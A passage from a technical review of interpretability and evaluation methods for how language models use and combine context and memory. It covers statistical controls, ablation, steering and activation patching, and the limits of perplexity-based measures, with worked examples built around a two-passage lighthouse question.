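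Two explanations that fit the same data may predict different results in new cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose choice of gender could depend on gender directly or on profession as a stand-in. Both explanations hold up reliably when tests are repeated, and only unusual inputs, where they predict different translations, can separate them. For the lighthouse question, the model might be picking the city nearest to the end of the prompt instead of integrating information. Reordering the sentences in passage B would test this without access to activations.

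### A thousand heads and one lucky layer

Language models have so many parts that some will pass almost any test by chance. If none of 1,024 attention heads is involved in integration, about 51 should still reach *p* < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00005. To get a *p*-value that low by comparing a model with random networks, researchers would need at least 20,479 random networks.

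If the question is whether any head stands out, a test can use fewer random networks by comparing only the highest head score in each with the highest in the trained network. Each random network then has as many chances as the trained one to produce a high score by luck, so 19 random networks are again enough for a *p* of 0.05.

When some false findings are acceptable, researchers can use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. Suppose five heads have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first head passes. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the sorted values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and accepts everything up to the last value that is below its threshold, so the first three heads pass.

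Neither method makes results from different heads independent evidence. Heads in the same network process the same text and share a residual stream, so one quirk of the prompts can affect hundreds of them.

Using the test data to choose the best layer has a similar effect. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 50% at each of 32 layers, and researchers test it on 100 balanced yes-or-no questions. Measured accuracy at each layer will typically be within about 5 points of 50%, but if the layers vary independently, the best one will average around 60%. Someone who reported only that layer would get a *p*-value of about 0.03. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows if the researchers also choose among heads, token positions and formulas.

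The remedy is to choose heads on one set of texts and test them on another. Oskin looked for the 16 heads in Mistral-7B that best predict the next word by copying from earlier in the text. He chose them on half of a group of novels, tested them on the other half, and then switched the halves. Thirteen of the 16 heads were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22. That agreement is more convincing than a high score would have been, because a head that scores well by chance is unlikely to do so on both halves.

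### Which errors the controls remove

One reply is that these are ordinary mistakes that better methods will fix. *Dead Salmons* largely agrees that they can be fixed, but notes that many of the fixes, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers keep introducing case by case. It also argues that these remedies take little compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the language model, and the test against random networks is valid however many are used.

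Errors from multiple comparisons and from selection on the test data are the easiest to remove, since corrections and separate test sets eliminate them almost completely. Repeating a search on new samples shows how large the estimation error is but doesn't remove it. For misspecification, researchers can report how badly their best explanation fits.

Random networks are a popular control, but they only rule out results that come from the words in the prompt or from the architecture alone. Training teaches a network many things besides integration. For example, a random network has no meaningful confidence in its answers, so a score that measured only confidence could be higher in the trained network than in every random one. A null model for integration has to keep the trained network and remove the need to combine information, as the one-passage version of the lighthouse question does.

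Unlike partial correlation, that comparison also controls for common causes that researchers haven't measured, as long as those causes affect both kinds of prompt equally. Difficulty is hard to equalize, because questions that require combining facts are usually harder, and matching the two kinds may mean choosing unusual examples.

These controls do not remove non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation fits the data equally well. A larger sample measures each explanation's fit more precisely, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one, and asking new kinds of questions to narrow them down.

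A measure can also predict a model's behaviour without showing what produces it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies small models trained to classify strings of brackets. In training, a model could do equally well by checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. A string such as ")(" separates the two rules, because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong. Models with a certain kind of attention head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the heads were a good predictor. Yet in one setting, disabling those heads did not change the models' behaviour on the new strings.

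## Interventions that test whether a signal is used

Probes, concentration scores and synergy scores only record what a network does, so testing whether a model uses a signal requires an intervention. For example, researchers had to disable attention heads in the bracket models to learn that the models sometimes worked without them. The main kinds of intervention are ablation, steering and activation patching.

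### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose a model answers the two-passage lighthouse question correctly, with a score for Lisbon that is 3 points higher than its score for Oslo.

In an ablation, researchers rerun the prompt but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zeros, noise or its average output over many prompts. If Lisbon's lead falls from 3 points to 0.5, the head mattered for this answer, but the result doesn't show what it contributed. The head may have carried "Varga" over from passage A or only detected that the question asks for a city. For the same reason, the ablations of synergistic heads couldn't show that those heads combine anything.

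To steer a model, researchers record activations from many prompts in which Varga designed the Marrick lighthouse and many in which Reke did. The difference between the two averages is a vector *d*. They then add α*d* to the activation in a new run, where α sets the strength. If the answer changes to Oslo, the vector can control the answer, but perhaps through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. In an extreme case, adding enough of the output matrix's vector for "Oslo" after the last layer will make the model follow almost any prompt with "Oslo", even one unrelated to lighthouses.

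The effect of steering also depends on its strength, α. At α = 1, steering moves the average activation of one group to the average of the other, so larger values go beyond the typical difference between the groups. Farahani and colleagues steered models between copying a passage and recalling what they had learned. It took a strength of 3 to make a model copy and 30 to make it recall. At 30, Gemma2-2B gave the remembered answer 66% of the time on one question set, up from almost never, but at 100 its output collapsed.

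In activation patching, researchers first run a donor prompt, here the version with the designers swapped, and save the activation at one place in the network. They then run the original prompt, overwrite the activation there with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer moves towards Oslo, the saved activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use. The two prompts contain the same words, so the difference must come from who designed which lighthouse.

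Researchers have to choose carefully where to patch. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always produces "Oslo", because the patch already contains the finished answer, so the result shows nothing about how the model computed it.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used patching to study how models choose between sources. The prompts in each pair had the same question and the same false passage, such as one in which London is the capital of France, and differed only in the instruction to ignore or follow the passage. The researchers trained models to obey both instructions and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. They found a single direction in one layer that switched the model between sources. The same direction also worked in related models that hadn't received this training.

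### Exchanging a signal between two prompts

A direction that switches the answer when edited might still play little part when the network runs unedited. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tests this with prompts that make a false claim about the colour of something and then ask for its colour. Only the claim's authority varies. One version states that the grass is "definitely purple", while another mentions "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. Qwen2.5-7B gave the prompt's answer for 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

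The researchers looked for the internal signal of authority in prompts where the claim was true. A model should answer "green" whether the prompt describes the grass as definitely green or only rumoured to be green, so the difference in activations between the two prompts shouldn't reflect which source the model followed. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for low authority from the average for high authority, both taken at the last token of the prompt.

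They first used this difference to steer the model, this time on prompts with false claims. Adding it at four times its normal size to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it at three times its normal size from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. In 76% of cases, the colour named in the prompt gained more than any of the other 11 candidates, so the effect wasn't just a preference for one colour. But these edits were several times larger than the average difference that the wording itself produces.

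For the main test, they exchanged values between matched prompts. Let *s* be the authority direction, scaled to length 1, and let *z* be how far an activation *h* extends along it. The edited activation is

*h′* = *h* + (*z*(donor) − *z*(recipient)) × *s*.

If *z* is 8 in the "definitely" run and 2 in the "rumor" run, the researchers add 6 units of *s* to the "rumor" activation and leave everything at right angles to *s* unchanged. They also do the reverse, subtracting 6 units of *s* from the "definitely" activation. The model produced both values, so the edit is no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. Exchanging values at a single layer had a smaller effect, so they exchanged them at eight layers in the same run.

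Shih and colleagues report that this exchange closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanges along random directions closed almost none of the gap.

These percentages need some care, because the formula adds the effects of both exchanges:

Gap closed = (rise after low-authority prompts get high values + fall after high-authority prompts get low values) ÷ original gap

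The rates of 90% and 14% are 76 points apart. If one exchange raises 14% to 40% and the other lowers 90% to 64%, each moves the rate by 26 points. The sum is 52 points, or 68% of the gap. If the direction carried the whole effect, each exchange would move the rate by 76 points, and the sum would be 200% of the gap. Each exchange therefore reproduced, on average, about 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The rest must be carried by other pathways or by directions that this method doesn't capture.

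The near-zero effect of random directions is weak evidence that the authority direction in particular matters, because activations may hardly vary along a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The researchers therefore also tested directions along which real activations differ, after removing the authority component. The authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these controls in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with random directions weighted by how much real activations vary, its effect was 1.2 times as large in Llama and marginally larger in OLMo. The evidence that this particular direction matters is therefore good for Qwen and much weaker for Llama and OLMo.

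Exchanging more dimensions reproduced more of the effect. On new subjects in Qwen, the average exchange reproduced 33% of the effect with the single authority direction, 69% with two directions and 84% with four. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with shuffled authority labels, two directions did at least as well as the correctly labelled pair in all 99 shuffles, and four directions did at least as well as the correctly labelled four in 66. The added directions clearly influence the answer, but nothing ties them to authority, so the 84% is not evidence that authority explains nearly all of the effect.

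### What carried over to other questions

Shih and colleagues then built a second task about what objects are made of. In an exchange, the direction and the values that the researchers insert along it might each transfer between tasks, so they tested them separately in Qwen.

| Questions | Direction learned from | Values taken from | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57% |
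| Materials | Colours | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 68% |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 74% |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 21% |

The directions transferred poorly. On questions about materials, the colour direction closed 9% of the gap, while the strongest control closed 4%. The values, each a single number per layer, transferred well. Replacing the individual values with the average for high or low authority worked about as well, closing 70% of the gap with averages from the colour task and 77% with averages from the materials task. Little more than a setting of "high" or "low" seems to have carried over. The comparison with averages is also exploratory, because the researchers selected it from a large set of outcomes after they knew the main result.

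A further experiment more clearly separates whether a signal can be read from whether the model uses it. With facts about states and countries, the authority direction from one domain identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.995). But swapping values along that direction at any one of the 28 layers changed the model's choice by at most 3.8 percentage points, while changing the authority in the prompt changed it by 45 to 49 points.

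This comparison somewhat disadvantages the direction, because the strong effects in the colour task came from exchanges at eight layers. But another result doesn't depend on the exchange. When the researchers added redundant statements to the prompts, the effect of authority on the answer shrank sharply, to 12 points for countries and 7 for states, while the model's internal signal of authority kept at least 90% of its strength.

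All these experiments concern source selection, since neither "purple" nor "green" needs a fact from both the prompt and memory.

### Heads that read and heads that recall

Other researchers look for the components that serve each source. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) described "memory heads" and "context heads", and found that removing one kind or the other could push models towards either source. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues made a more detailed map in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a method that traces a model's answer backwards through the network and gives each attention head a share of the credit. They compared each head's share when the model answered from a false passage with its share when the model answered correctly without any passage. They called the 100 heads whose share rose most with the passage "in-context heads", and the 100 at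 the other end "parametric heads".

Removing 20 of the relevant heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the question set and the type of passage. Removing random heads had hardly any effect. The relevant heads were selected using one question set, but removing them also hurt performance on another.

The two groups were not fully independent. Removing parametric heads did little harm when a passage was available, but removing in-context heads hurt performance even without one. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into those that read the question, mostly in the middle layers, and those that copy the answer from the passage, in later layers. The model still needs the first kind when there is no passage, because it has to read the question.

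They tested this by moving head outputs between prompts. They saved the outputs of question-reading heads from a prompt that asked about a detail of one person's life, then inserted those outputs into a run whose prompt contained someone else's biography and no question. Llama gave the corresponding detail from the new biography 95% of the time, compared with 18% with outputs from random heads. Moving the outputs of parametric heads could carry a fact about one person into a question about another, but this worked only 39% of the time, compared with 7% for random heads.

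Taking the two ends of a ranking always yields two groups, even if most heads do some of both jobs. Kahardipraja's team acknowledges that some heads in the middle are not specialised. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) argues that even highly influential heads contribute to the use of both sources. Li, Chen and Tong took the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the passage's answer when the passage was a single altered sentence, then removed the same heads when the passage was a longer, coherent false paragraph.

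| Head removed | Change in the passage answer's probability, altered sentence | Change with a coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads worked against the passage with the altered sentence but supported it with the coherent paragraph. A label such as "memory head" would therefore be right for only one of these two kinds of prompt.

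This shows that a head's role depends on the prompt. It is weaker evidence that one head carries both kinds of information in the same run, because a head could do one job on one prompt and another on the next. Li and colleagues support the stronger claim with a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, in which ordinary training produces heads that serve both purposes.

The effects of removing heads were also not additive. On the coherent paragraphs, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten brought it back down to 0.14. Each edit changes the input to later heads, so removing a head may have a different effect when nine others are also removed. The researchers' steering method avoids part of this problem by running the model twice. The first run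 is unedited and supplies the outputs of the chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a later study of factual recall, concludes from these results that editing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

### Two directions instead of one

If a model can draw on both sources at once, a single direction can't describe how it does so. Islam and colleagues prove that any single direction that responds to both sources produces the same reading for infinitely many combinations of the two. ReDeEP's subtraction has the same problem, since it can't distinguish two large contributions from two small ones.

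They therefore learn two perpendicular directions, one for the passage and one for memory. To learn the memory direction, they run the model with an instruction to use both sources and replace the value along a trial direction with the value from a run in which the model may use only memory. They adjust the direction until the replacement makes the model give its remembered answer. They learn the passage direction in the same way.

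This removes the ambiguity in principle, but some of it returns when they report each source's contribution as a share, dividing each value's size by the sum of both sizes. Contributions of 5 and 4 then give 56% and 44%, and so do 0.5 and 0.4. Because the two shares always add up to 100%, they again provide only one independent number, the balance between the sources.

Their evidence that two dimensions are enough is also weaker than it looks. They report that two dimensions explain essentially all the variation in the answer activations, but their formula gives strong dimensions far more weight than the usual one does. If the three largest singular values, which measure how far the data extends along each dimension, were 10, 5 and 3, the first two dimensions would account for 93% of the variation by the usual formula and 99% by theirs. The two strongest dimensions in the data may also differ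 from the two directions they learned.

When Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in retrieval tasks, its activations leaned more towards memory, while they were more balanced when it responded faithfully. The researchers describe this as a causal alignment, but in this experiment they only measured activations along the learned directions. An intervention would have to change the value along the memory direction while the model responds and check whether hallucinations become more or less common.

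The main limitation for studying integration is that the method describes an activation as a passage part plus a memory part. This description would be the same whether later layers use the parts jointly or simply add their effects.

### Finding a passage and combining passages

A model has to find two passages before it can combine them, and a few attention heads do much of the finding. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such heads in *HeadMem* to build a compact memory for long documents. They measured how much attention each head put on the answer in the document when given a bare question, and kept the top 16 of 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

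To test whether the model itself relies on these heads, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero while the model read documents of 32,000 tokens. They compared the damage with the damage from zeroing random sets of heads in the same layers. The last column gives the chosen heads' rank among the random sets, as in the test against random networks.

| Model | Heads masked | Score before | Score after | Median for random sets | Random sets at least as harmful | *p* |
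|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 3 of 23 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 0 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0 of 23 | 0.04 |

Ma and colleagues report significant differences for all three, but they compare the chosen heads with the average of the random sets, which doesn't show whether the chosen set stands out among them. In Llama, the fall from 82.5 to 54.4 is large, but three random sets did as much damage or more. The researchers traced the harm from the five most damaging random sets to two heads in layer 8 that their selection had missed. Masking one of these alone caused a 17-point drop. So the 16 chosen heads matter, but selecting heads by their attention to the answer doesn't find every head that matters.

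The selected heads work largely by matching words. When a word from the question also occurs in the document, Llama's selected heads put 9% of that word's attention just after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads. On the lighthouse question, matching "Marrick" would lead to the sentence that names Varga as the designer. But the question doesn't contain "Varga", so the model has to find her name in the document before it can distinguish her birthplace from Reke's.

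The same problem appears in a task where a value passes through a chain of five variables. The question contains the value, which leads to the first statement, but the later statements share no word with the question. Using the question alone, the heads never selected all five statements, and they clearly failed on the later links of the chain. They do appear able to find some evidence that shares no word with the question. On NoLiMa, a test designed to have no words in common between question and evidence, Ma's method scored 34.8 on documents of 8,000 tokens, while a standard keyword search scored 9.0.

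The models did much better once they had the evidence. Ma's team kept the amount of text the same but made sure it included all five statements. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama's score on the chains rose from 35.8 to 98.8, and Qwen's rose from 23.0 to 92.2. Llama scored only 60.8 when given the whole document. On questions from HotpotQA, adding both supporting paragraphs raised Llama's score from 48.8 to 63.8, so missing evidence was only part of the difficulty there.

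The researchers conclude that the model can combine the statements and that its weakness is finding them. The result for chains fits this conclusion, but the task may allow a shortcut. The answer is a list of all the variables in a chain, so if the text contained only that chain, a model could score perfectly by listing every variable in the text. The selected text also included parts of other chains, which makes the shortcut harder to use. Including complete competing chains would be a stricter test of whether the model follows the links.

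### What can go wrong inside an edited network

An ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because other components may compensate. Suppose one head contributes 2 of the 3 points by which Lisbon leads. Without it, the lead should fall to 1. But if a later head that normally adds nothing now adds 1.5 points, the lead falls only to 2.5, and the first head seems to contribute only half a point. Researchers call this self-repair. They can detect it by running the ablation twice, once with later components held at their normal outputs and once with those components free to change. The lead falls by 2 points in the first run, which is the head's direct effect, and by half a point in the second.

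Edits can also put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Multiplying feed-forward outputs by ten, as in the ReDeEP experiments, is an obvious case, but setting an output to zero can do the same. If a head's output along some direction is always between 4 and 6, later layers may depend on a value near 5. Setting the output to zero removes this nearly constant value along with any information about the prompt. Replacing the output with its average keeps the nearly constant value.

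Using natural values doesn't fully solve this, because a patch can combine values that never occur together. In the authority experiment, the text still describes a rumour while one part of the activation has the value for a definite statement. In the last of the eight exchanges, a value from an unedited donor run enters a run that seven earlier edits have changed.

A subtler problem is that patching along a single direction can activate a pathway that is inactive in both original runs. For example, an activation might have only two numbers. The first encodes who designed the lighthouse, but no later layer uses it. The second is used by later layers but is always 0. The activation is (1, 0) in the donor run and (−1, 0) in the recipient.

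Patching both numbers turns the recipient's activation into (1, 0) and doesn't affect the answer, since later layers don't use the first number. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does change the answer. The donor's value along that direction is 1/√2 and the recipient's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 units of it, or (1, 1), and moves the recipient from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers respond to the second number, which is now 1, a value neither prompt produced. It then looks as though the model had been storing the designer along the diagonal direction.

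This subspace illusion is a particular risk when researchers train a direction to change the answer, as Islam's team did, because training rewards any direction that works. A direction calculated as the difference between two averages is safer. In the example, that difference is (2, 0), which excludes the inactive second number. Shih and colleagues used such a difference, but they calculated it from prompts with true claims and applied it to prompts with false ones, so it could include something that varies only when the claims are true. Patching the whole activation at the same place is a useful check. If a single direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, the direction is probably activating a normally inactive pathway.

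### Changing each source alone and both together

These methods can test for integration only if researchers change more than one source. Minder and colleagues use separate sets of prompts to change the instruction, the remembered answer and the passage's answer, one at a time. With the four versions of the lighthouse passages, researchers can change two sources both separately and together, this time inside the network.

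Let passage A come first. One donor run has the designers swapped in passage A, and another has the birthplaces swapped in passage B. The recipient is the original prompt. At a chosen layer, researchers would run four conditions:

1. Leave all activations unchanged.
2. Replace the activations at passage A's tokens with those from the run with swapped designers.
3. Replace the activations at passage B's tokens with those from the run with swapped birthplaces.
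4. Make both replacements.

Each time, they record *s*, the score for Lisbon minus the score for Oslo, and then calculate

Interaction = *s*(neither) − *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *s*(both).

As in the swapping test, this is zero if the contributions simply add up. Here are invented scores for four models.

| Replacement | Combines both passages | Adds separate contributions | Uses only passage B | Replacements cause damage |
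|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Passage A | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Passage B | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Interaction | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column shows that the interaction can be positive even when the model hasn't combined anything. If any replacement disrupts the network, the first does most of the damage and the second adds little, so the formula gives 2. The signs are more informative. In a model that combines the passages, either replacement alone changes the answer to Oslo, and making both changes it back to Lisbon, the right answer, which damage is very unlikely to do.

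Researchers should therefore count the sets of four that show the complete pattern. If a model picked one of the two cities at random each time, one set in 16 would show the complete pattern by luck, or about 12 sets in 200.

Replacing activations at the input to the first layer is the same as editing the text, so the scores there must match those from the ordinary swapping test, which provides a check that the software works. At deeper layers, the activations at passage B's tokens may already contain information from passage A, so activations taken from the run with swapped birthplaces could carry traces of the original designers. Blocking attention from passage B to passage A in all the runs would prevent this, but it would also disable any combining that the model normally does at those tokens.

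A good control is to keep both passages and ask the model who designed the Marrick lighthouse, comparing its scores for Varga and Reke. Replacing the activations at passage A should reverse the answer, while replacing those at passage B should have no effect. Another control is to use replacement activations from a run in which an irrelevant detail changed, such as the height of the two lighthouses. If this also changes the score for Lisbon, the replacements themselves are disturbing the network.

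Repeating the test layer by layer could show roughly when each fact reaches later tokens. If replacing passage A stops having an effect after layer 12 and replacing passage B stops having an effect after layer 18, the information from A probably reaches later tokens in earlier layers than the information from B. Researchers could also apply the same four conditions to the outputs of individual heads to find out which ones combine the facts.

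The design is harder to apply when one of the sources is the model's memory. Researchers can edit the prompt to change which architect a passage names, but not to swap two birthplaces stored in the model's weights. Minder's team changed the remembered answer by asking about Italy instead of France, which also changed the question. Swapping only the birthplaces would require editing the weights, or finding an activation that encodes an architect's birthplace but not the architect's identity.

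## What perplexity, generation scores and source-changing tests detect

Patching and steering require access to a model's activations. Most evaluations use only its outputs, either the probabilities it assigns to a text or the answers it writes. Outputs are closer to what users care about than concentration or synergy scores are, but a model that never connects the two lighthouse passages would still score well on several common output measures.

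### How perplexity hides a failure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. For a text of *n* tokens,

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens)]

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity is calculated from an average over all tokens, so it can hide a failure on the few that require the model to combine sources. If a text has 1,000 tokens and only ten of them require this, those ten make up just 1% of the tokens in the average.

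| Probability of each of the ten tokens | Average for the other 990 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 7.29 |
| 0.01 | 2 nats | 7.58 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 nats | 7.22 |

In the top row, the average is (10 × 0.69 + 990 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 1.987 nats, which gives a perplexity of exp(1.987) = 7.29. The model in the middle row fails almost completely on the ten tokens, yet its perplexity is only 4% higher. The model in the bottom row fails just as badly on those tokens but makes the other 990 about 5% more probable, which gives it the lowest perplexity of the three.

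Real texts seem to have a similar imbalance. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the earlier part of each text from a model to find the shortest remaining stretch from which it could still predict the next token. For 75% to 80% of the positions they sampled, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in long government reports and meeting transcripts. They kept only positions that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, so the share across all positions may be lower. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. Both findings can be true because extra context can make a token slightly more probable even when the model could predict it without that context.

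Perplexity also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a more accurate model can have a worse score. Suppose two models answer lighthouse questions by choosing between two cities. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity on the answers is 1.65. The second is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is higher, at 2.01, because each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its total loss, compared with 1.6 for the first model.

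In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off and prove a related result about copying strings of bits. If a transformer of a common type can copy some infinitely long string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with perplexity arbitrarily close to perfect. The error may be in a single bit, which has little effect on perplexity because perplexity is averaged over the whole string.

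They also trained a small transformer to tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, a longer version of the exclusive-or structure in the lighthouse question. On strings of the same lengths as the training data, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On much longer strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

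### When perplexities are not comparable

Two perplexities are comparable only if both models predict the same text, split into the same tokens. Suppose two models each give a whole text a probability of exp(−200). One splits it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of exp(2), or 7.39. The other splits it into 125 tokens and has a perplexity of exp(1.6), or 4.95, although it predicts the text no better. For this reason, *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) argues against comparing perplexities across tokenizers and test texts.

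Dividing by the text's length in bytes solves the tokenizer problem. If the text is 500 bytes long, both models score 0.58 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes doesn't help if the models are scored on different texts, or if one model is given more of the preceding text than the other.

Perplexity may not predict long-context performance even when models are compared fairly. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with the same data and tokenizer but different architectural details, then extended them to handle long texts. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4. Perplexity before the extension explained between 1% and 39% of the variation, depending on the test text, and the training loss at the end of the extension explained only 6%. The models had very similar scores on ordinary text, which limits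 how much of the variation those scores could explain, but it also means that perplexity barely distinguished models whose HELMET scores differed by up to 26 points.

### Scoring only the tokens that need context

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LongPPL, a version of perplexity that leaves out tokens that don't depend on distant text. A separate evaluator model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if the longer context raises its probability more than 7.4-fold (2 nats of log-probability) and the result is above 13.5% (a log-probability of −2). LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on these key tokens alone.

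If the evaluator picked exactly the ten tokens in the example above, LongPPL would rise from 2 to 100. Across a range of models, LongPPL also tracked benchmark scores far better than ordinary perplexity did. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure should have a correlation with those scores close to −1.

| Correlation with | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
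| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Differences between tokenizers may have made ordinary perplexity look like a worse measure than it is. But Bertsch and colleagues also found that LongPPL closely tracked RULER and HELMET among models that share a tokenizer.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a companion score for tokens that the evaluator predicts better from nearby text alone. Reporting both scores would show that the model in the bottom row of the first table improved on ordinary tokens but failed on the others.

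LongPPL is unreliable when a text has too few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten because their scores are sometimes extremely large. LongPPL is also less useful on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with performance, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

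LongPPL results also depend on which model selects the key tokens. Fang and colleagues report that LongPPL stops distinguishing between models if each model selects its own. This is probably because a model that makes little use of distant text would select only the few tokens where it happens to succeed.

LongPPL's main limitation as a measure of integration is that it selects tokens by distance. A name that appeared once, 10,000 tokens earlier, can be a key token even though the model only has to copy it. "Lisbon" in the lighthouse question can't be a key token, because both passages fit into about 60 tokens.

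### Likelihood with and without a source

A more direct repair is to remove a source and see how much less probable the answer becomes. For a sentence in an answer,

Gap = average over its tokens of [ln *p*(token | sources and earlier text) − ln *p*(token | earlier text)]

A gap near zero suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the sources. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) used this gap to find unsupported sentences in RAGTruth. Across the six models used to compute the probabilities, the gap had an AUC between 0.717 and 0.745, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity. ReDeEP's results on the same collection largely disappeared when each task was examined separately, but Bouke's did not. A version that combines several such measurements with perplexity and length had AUCs of 0.736 on business descriptions, 0.775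 on summaries and 0.800 on answers to questions.

On RAGBench, a collection of short answers, the same version reached only 0.634. Bouke's explanation is that the scoring model has often learned these answers in training, so removing the passage changes little. For example, if a passage correctly states where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, a model that had learned this fact would give the answer a high probability without the passage.

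Removing one passage at a time gives more detail. Here are invented probabilities for the lighthouse question.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Lisbon" | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | – |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A only | 0.05 | 2.89 |

Removing passage A has a much smaller effect because passage B has already narrowed the answer to two cities. Bouke returns the passage whose removal has the largest effect as the likely support for a sentence. Here it would return B, although the answer needs both passages. Three annotators judged that such passages fully supported the sentence in 58% of 120 cases and at least partly in 82.5%. Some of the partly supported sentences could rest on several passages, which Bouke lists as a weakness of the method. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may have no effect, making a well-supported sentence look unsupported.

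*SCORE* (2026) works at a finer scale, removing one claim at a time from the retrieved text and measuring the change in the answer's probability. Both methods measure how much each source contributes, but this doesn't show whether the model combined them, because sources whose effects merely add up also contribute. If a different model scored the answer, the results, like InterpDetect's, don't show how the model that wrote it used its sources.

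A source can also be lost without changing the answer. *SELD* (2026) looks for such losses after a long context is compressed. When the answer stayed the same, it did better in every comparison than a LUMINA-based score that measures how far the output probabilities move at the first token of the answer. When the answer changed, its advantage was smaller and sometimes absent.

### Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE

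Generation scores compare what a model writes with a reference answer. Exact match is 1 if the two are the same, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, calculates the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for its two-, three- and four-word sequences. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the two texts share. Its F1 version is twice that count divided by the combined length of the texts in words.

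Suppose the reference sentence is "Ilse Varga, who designed the Marrick lighthouse, was born in Lisbon", and exact match compares the model's answer with "Lisbon" alone.

| Answer | Exact match | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
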